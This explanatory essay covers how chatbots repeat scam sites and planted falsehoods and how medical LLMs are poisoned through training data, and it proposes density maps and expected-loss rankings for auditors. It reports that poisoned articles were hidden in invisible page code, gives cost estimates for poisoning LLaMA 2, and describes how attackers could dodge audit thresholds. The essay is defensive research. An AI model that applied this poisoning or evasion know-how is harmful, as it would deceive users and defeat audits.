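Fraudsters have an obvious reason to fill gaps in search results. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test by the company Podqi in which researchers asked three chatbots where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and which regional websites they had. The test produced 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026).

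Risky sites, such as shops that impersonated real retailers or sold counterfeits, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away.

Scam sites were most likely to replace the real sites of smaller brands, and they came up especially often in answers to questions about regional websites. Both results fit the idea of a data void. A small shoe brand may have no separate site for Germany, so a copycat with a German web address could be the only page that seems to answer the question. However, the published figures don't include the number of genuine pages about each brand, and fraudsters may prefer to copy brands that do less to protect their names.

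Gaps in reliable web coverage can also develop around well-known brands. Android Authority reported in June 2026 that scammers had copied the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe chain, after it stopped operating as an independent retailer. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned shops of this kind in ChatGPT's shopping results. Training data must include years of text about the chain, but a model can't determine from that text which website is genuine now.

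### Whether search makes obscure topics safer

Search makes accidental errors less common, because when an assistant has learned little about an obscure fact, any page more reliable than its memory improves its answer. But search also makes deliberate manipulation much easier. Graf and colleagues estimate that someone who wanted 250 false comments to survive into a training set would have to try posting on about 190,000 web pages. Planting a falsehood where an assistant will find it through search may take one article written in an afternoon. An accuracy test on ordinary questions would show the drop in accidental errors but not this risk, because nobody has planted false pages about most obscure facts.

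A true page offers some protection against a false one, but models sometimes repeat the false page anyway. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the search-marketing company Ahrefs invented a brand, gave it an official website with answers to common questions, and published a false account of it on Medium. Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all favored the Medium article over the official answers and repeated the article's false claims about the brand's founder and location. Another model never made anything up, but it also never used the official website.

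This was one company's test of one brand, but it fits the finding about where pages appear. Accurate information about a small business is often on its own little-known website, which assistants may rarely cite, while anyone can post false claims on sites that assistants cite often. Assistants may also rely less on established sources than ordinary search does. Grossman (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared results for 11,500 queries and found that traditional Google search was more likely than Google's AI tools to draw on popular, government or educational websites.

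Fact-checkers can fill a gap in web coverage after a false claim appears, with mixed results. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about those claims.

False pages can gain credibility when other sources cite them. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to test AI systems, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Chatbots began describing the disease as real, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that some scientists cited her bogus papers. An assistant that later searched for the disease could find those citations and mistake them for independent confirmation.

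Search therefore helps models answer questions about obscure topics, but it also makes those answers easier to manipulate by publishing false pages. The risk is greatest when no true page exists. A falsehood drawn from search is still usually easier to correct than one stored in the model's weights. Once the false page is gone and the search index has updated, the model can stop repeating the claim without retraining, provided that no developer has collected the page for training in the meantime.

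## Using a density map to decide what to check

An auditor can't check everything a chatbot might tell people about every small company, disease and town, so they have to choose. A density map shows where a model had little training data. Sparse data alone is a poor reason to check a topic, because errors hardly matter if few people ask about it and wrong answers do no harm.

### Ranking topics by expected loss

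A more useful ranking estimates how much harm wrong answers on each topic are likely to do:

expected loss = Q × P × H × U

Q is the number of questions people ask about the topic in a given period, and P is the probability that an answer is wrong. H is the harm done when someone acts on a wrong answer, and U is the probability that nobody notices the error in time. An answer can be wrong by accident or because someone changed it, so P has two parts:

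P = e + (1 − e) × a × s

Here e is the ordinary error rate, a is the probability that someone tries to plant a falsehood, and s is the probability that the attempt succeeds.

Density mainly affects *e* and *s*. It may also affect *U*, since Peng and colleagues found that participants were worse at spotting altered details on obscure topics. Density doesn't indicate how much harm an error would do, and *a* depends on who would gain from the falsehood.

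The table applies the rule to three invented cases. One unit of harm is the cost of believing a wrong founding year.

| | Treating a rare disease | Voting rules in a local election | Founding year of a famous company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a month (Q) | 2,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Ordinary error rate (e) | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chance of an attempt (a) | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that it succeeds (s) | 50% | 60% | 1% |
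| Chance of a wrong answer (P) | 20.0% | 15.4% | 0.5% |
| Harm (H) | 500 | 50 | 1 |
| Chance nobody notices (U) | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Expected loss | about 100,000 | about 27,000 | about 1,500 |

An error rate of 20% for the rare disease is not extreme, because Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even with the relevant symptoms in the prompt. Yi and colleagues counted about 23 papers in PubMed that mention Evans syndrome, a rare blood disorder, compared with 106,138 for type 1 diabetes.

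The disease comes first because errors about it are common and dangerous. If people asked only who first described it, the harm might be one unit and the expected loss would fall to 200, the lowest of the three. The election's expected loss would drop to about 270 if questions fell to 50 a month after polling day. In both cases the amount of training text would stay the same.

A famous company can also be the first thing to check. Suppose people ask for its customer-service number instead of its founding year, and fraudsters want them to call a fake one. With a 20% chance of an attempt and a harm of 100 units, the expected loss is about 210,000, twice that of the disease, even though an attempt still succeeds only 1% of the time.

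These estimates are rough. If each of the four main factors is off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 16. The disease and the election could therefore easily swap ranks, but the disease and the company's founding year are much less likely to.

The time checking takes also matters. If a specialist needs 40 hours to find 80% of the errors about the disease, each hour prevents a loss of about 2,000. If a clerk with the official election notices can find 90% of the errors about the election in five hours, each hour prevents a loss of about 4,900. The election claims should then be checked first, even though their expected loss is lower.

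### Looking up text only for obscure subjects

Some systems already use popularity to make a similar choice. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a subject's popularity to decide when a model should receive outside text before answering. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 types of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views.

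The strongest of the ten models tested, a version of GPT-3, correctly answered about 35% of the questions from memory. On the 4,000 least popular questions, it correctly answered 19%, compared with 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters. Increasing model size mostly improved answers about popular subjects.

Outside text helped on balance, but it also caused errors. When the researchers gave GPT-3 the top passage from a Wikipedia search, its accuracy rose from 34% to 41%. GPT-3 corrected its answers to 17% of the questions but lost right answers to another 10%. The passage contained the right answer for 88% of the questions GPT-3 corrected and only 14% of those it newly got wrong. A perfect rule for deciding when to use the passage would have raised accuracy to 51%.

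In Mallen and colleagues' Adaptive Retrieval, a model looks up text only when the subject's page views fall below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each relation because popularity matters more for some relations than for others. For example, models could often guess a person's country from their name, but they needed to have learned who directed a film.

The best version of Adaptive Retrieval had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering questions about popular subjects. It reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points better than any method that treated all questions alike. Adaptive Retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half. On EntityQuestions, which has few popular subjects, it saved 15% and was as accurate as looking up text every time.

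The right threshold depended on the model. With a keyword search, GPT-3 needed outside text for only 40% of the questions, while the smallest models needed it for almost all. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little from the rule.

Later work replaced page views with counts from training text. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched OLMo 2's 4-trillion-token training text while the model was answering. If the entities in a question appear fewer than 1,000 times on average, the system looks up text before the model starts writing. It then checks each sentence the model writes. If the subject and object of a claim never appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the training text, the system searches for evidence and the model rewrites the sentence.

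On questions that require several facts, a 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 20.1% of the time without outside text. The best rival method raised this to 25.3%, and QuCo-RAG to 32.7%. For entities that appeared ten times or fewer, QuCo-RAG scored 10 to 17 points higher than the model alone. Two methods that relied on the model's own uncertainty also looked up text, but barely improved on the model alone for these entities.

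Removing QuCo-RAG's check on entity pairs lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, while removing its check on single entities lowered it by 2.5. A pair count of zero is more informative than a positive count, because two entities may appear together by coincidence. However, QuCo-RAG also builds its search queries from the subject and relation of the doubtful claim, so better searches may explain part of its advantage.

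### Mapping where medical text comes from

The number of documents behind a fact doesn't show who could have written them. Alber and colleagues examined this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by searching The Pile for 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They found over 14 million references, in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents, according to TechSpot. AMPLYFI (2025), a market-intelligence company, reports that 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile came from vulnerable parts of the corpus, such as web text that nobody vets.

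These topics had more than 230,000 references each on average, so a density map would mark most of them as well covered. But if AMPLYFI's percentage refers to individual mentions, more than a quarter of those references come from sources where someone could add false pages. A map of medical knowledge should therefore record both how much text there is and how much of it comes from sources with editorial control.

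To measure the harm, the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text with medical misinformation written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered corpus gave more false answers about the targeted topics and more harmful answers about other medical subjects. When the researchers reduced the false text to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of answers still contained incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a different measure for the same proportion of false text, a 4.8% rise in harmful responses to adversarial prompts.

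The figure of 7% is hard to interpret without the error rate of an unaltered model, and patients don't typically ask adversarial questions. The study also didn't compare rare conditions with common ones, so it doesn't test the sparsity hypothesis. It does suggest that a large amount of true text gives only limited protection.

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. At 500 tokens each, the articles would make up 0.001% of the training text. The estimate assumes that a larger corpus requires more poisoned text, which was not the case when Souly and colleagues planted trigger phrases. It also doesn't account for articles that a developer's filters would remove. NYU Langone, where the study's senior researchers work, reports that the team showed how to hide false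 articles in web page code that visitors can't see but a crawler could collect.

Standard tests did not reveal the damage, as the altered models scored about as well as unaltered ones on five medical benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on false medical data. U in the expected-loss rule should therefore be high for any developer who relies on such benchmarks. Changing the prompts and further instruction tuning did not fix the altered models.

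Alber and colleagues had more success with a screening program that picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks whether the claimed relationship between them appears in an expert-validated knowledge graph. The program caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines this rate with the share of flagged passages that are harmful, was 85.7%, so about 80% of the flagged passages were harmful. That share would be lower in ordinary use if harmful passages were less common than in the test.

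For the rare disease in the table, a screen that caught 91.9% of the errors would reduce the expected loss from about 100,000 to about 8,100. But the screen might do worse on rare diseases than on the topics in the study. If the graph lacks a true but rarely documented treatment, the program could flag a correct answer as false.

### Density and the model's own uncertainty

An auditor who can query a model doesn't have to rely on document counts. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) compared several signals for deciding when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model should look up text, using 500 questions from each of six sets. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer. Text frequency comes from a reference corpus, since Llama's training data is private. Uncertainty measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible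 next tokens.

| Question set | Never look up | Always look up | Page views | Text frequency | Graph connections | Model uncertainty | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 60.8 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 65.0 | 73.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 37.4 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 50.0 |
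| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 40.8 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 16.4 |

Marina and colleagues emphasise that the outside signals perform about as well as uncertainty and take less compute. But none of the three outside signals beat the better fixed policy, either always or never looking up text, by more than 0.2 points. Uncertainty beat it by up to 1.4 points, which is only seven questions out of 500. All the signals fell far short of choosing perfectly when to look up text.

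This is much less encouraging than the PopQA result. One likely reason is that PopQA covers a wide range of popularity, while Mallen and colleagues found that sets such as Natural Questions consist mostly of questions about popular subjects, so popularity does less to distinguish them. Marina and colleagues also found that the outside signals correlated strongly with uncertainty, and that combining them added little.

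Agreement between answers is another signal that takes little compute to measure. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 methods on the same six sets. On Natural Questions, a method that measured the similarity of several sampled answers reached 51.2% accuracy and looked up text for 58% of the questions. A more complex method, which compared answers across languages or models, reached 49.4% and called the model about 29 times per question. The simpler method sampled answers to one wording of each question, but an auditor could compare answers to different wordings in the same way.

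Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, compared counts with the model's confidence as predictors of whether its answers were right. They counted how often word sequences from the questions and answers appeared in RedPajama, the model's training text of 1.3 trillion tokens. For open questions, the counts ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one about 60% of the time (chance is 50%). The best single predictor was the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Adding counts to the probabilities raised the best classifier's accuracy from 77.6% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 64.2% to 73.3% on Natural Questions, though the second gain is very uncertain.

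Counts of word sequences are a crude measure of support for a fact, which may be why they did worse than the entity-pair counts in QuCo-RAG. It is therefore reasonable to use the model's confidence where it is available and add entity-pair counts for the rarest facts, where confidence seems least reliable.

All these experiments test predictions of whether an answer is wrong, not whether someone could change it. Confidence and agreement can also miss a falsehood that someone has already planted. A model trained to give 1985 as Lattice's founding year may do so confidently however the question is worded. Counting the training documents that support each answer could reveal the problem. A confident answer of 1985 would need explaining if twelve documents gave 1983 and none gave 1985.

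Connectedness is more useful once auditors have found a planted falsehood, because Zhang and colleagues' work on errors that spread between facts can help them choose which other facts to retest. A developer who retrains the model to correct the falsehood can use popularity anchoring to limit further damage.

High stakes don't make a belief easier to change, but they raise H and often give someone a reason to try.

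### An experiment that would compare the signals

No experiment has yet tested the same dose of false text on many facts with known document counts and compared how well each signal predicts which beliefs change. Churina and colleagues came closest by using the same shares of false text for every fact, but they had no document counts and hardly any obscure facts. Peng and colleagues had only ten pairs of topics. Du and colleagues found that document counts correlated only weakly with susceptibility, but they changed the prompt instead of the training text.

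A suitable experiment would start with an OLMo model, whose training text is public. The researchers would choose 1,200 facts, 200 in each of six bands, from facts found in fewer than ten training documents to facts found in more than 100,000. They would read samples of the documents to check how many actually state each fact. Before the experiment began, the model would have to prefer the true answer for each of these facts across several wordings. A separate group would contain facts the model doesn't know, to measure how easily false text creates a belief where the model had none.

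Each fact would get one false answer. The researchers would match the bands on the type of relation, the number of valid answers, the connectedness of the true answer and the model's initial probability of giving the false answer. Matching on that probability tests whether document counts predict manipulability beyond what the false answer's plausibility predicts. The researchers should also run an unmatched version, because an auditor choosing among real topics can't hold plausibility constant.

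They would then train copies of the model on 100 false documents per fact, mixed with the same clean text each time. Other copies would get 10 or 1,000 documents per fact, in case 100 changes almost all of the answers or almost none. Each batch would be small and cover unrelated subjects, to limit how much the changed facts interfere with each other. Control copies would train on matching true documents, to show how many answers change because of the extra training alone.

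A fact would count as flipped only if the model preferred the planted answer across new wordings, kept it when challenged and still gave it after further training on clean text. The researchers would record other wrong answers separately. With 200 facts per band and a flip rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about seven points, so a ten-point difference between two bands would be barely detectable.

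Before the false training, the researchers would record each fact's document count and page views, the model's confidence in it, how consistent the model's answers are across rewordings, and how connected the answer is. They could then score each signal by how often it ranked a fact that flipped as more vulnerable than one that did not. If document counts scored 75% and confidence 60%, a density map would be worth making. If counts added nothing once confidence was known, auditors could skip the map for any model whose probabilities they can see.

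The flip rates would also replace some of the guesswork in the expected-loss rule, because they estimate s for each band of document counts.

### Objections to relying on the map

Obscure topics have few sources to check against, and some of those are poor, such as Wikidata's entries on the headquarters of obscure companies. But a check needs only one authoritative source. A town's election office can confirm its polling hours even if no other website mentions them. If no such source exists, a map can still be useful. A developer can train the model to decline or to state where its answer came from, and Min and colleagues suggest using document counts to decide which subjects need more training data.

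Attackers can use a density map too. Even without one, they can check page views, search several public corpora, and use a search engine to see whether a reliable page answers a question. A published list of high-stakes facts with only one or two supporting documents would still save them work, so it makes sense to publish broad results by topic and keep the detailed list private.

An attacker may guess how auditors choose what to check, so secrecy isn't enough. If auditors check only facts that appear in fewer than ten documents, an attacker could target one that appears in 15. Auditors can counter this by reserving perhaps a fifth of their checks for randomly chosen topics.

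**Outsiders can only estimate a density map of closed training data.** There is some evidence that these estimates work. Kandpal and colleagues found that facts that are rare in one public corpus tend to be rare in others. Min and colleagues used OLMo 2's training text to decide when GPT-5-chat needed outside information. On 2WikiMultihopQA, this raised the share of exactly right answers from 50.1% to 59.7%, while the best alternative reached 51.0%.

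That result shows that public counts can help correct a closed model's errors, but not that they can predict which of its beliefs are easiest to change. Developers could make outsiders' maps more accurate by publishing document counts by topic, without releasing the text.

**Most questions are about famous facts.** Suppose people ask about a million facts, and the number of questions about each fact follows Zipf's law. The 1,000 most popular facts account for about 52% of questions, and the other 999,000 for about 48%. If the model is wrong 2% of the time on the first group and 30% of the time on the second, about 93% of its wrong answers concern the less popular facts.

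However, if all errors are equally harmful, an auditor who can check only 1,000 facts by hand would prevent far more harm by choosing the popular ones. Correcting them would fix about 1% of all answers, compared with about 0.014% for 1,000 facts chosen at random from the rest. Manual checks therefore suit popular facts and the few obscure ones where an error could do serious harm. For the other obscure facts, only automatic methods, such as looking up outside text or screening answers against a knowledge graph, can cover enough facts to reduce errors much.
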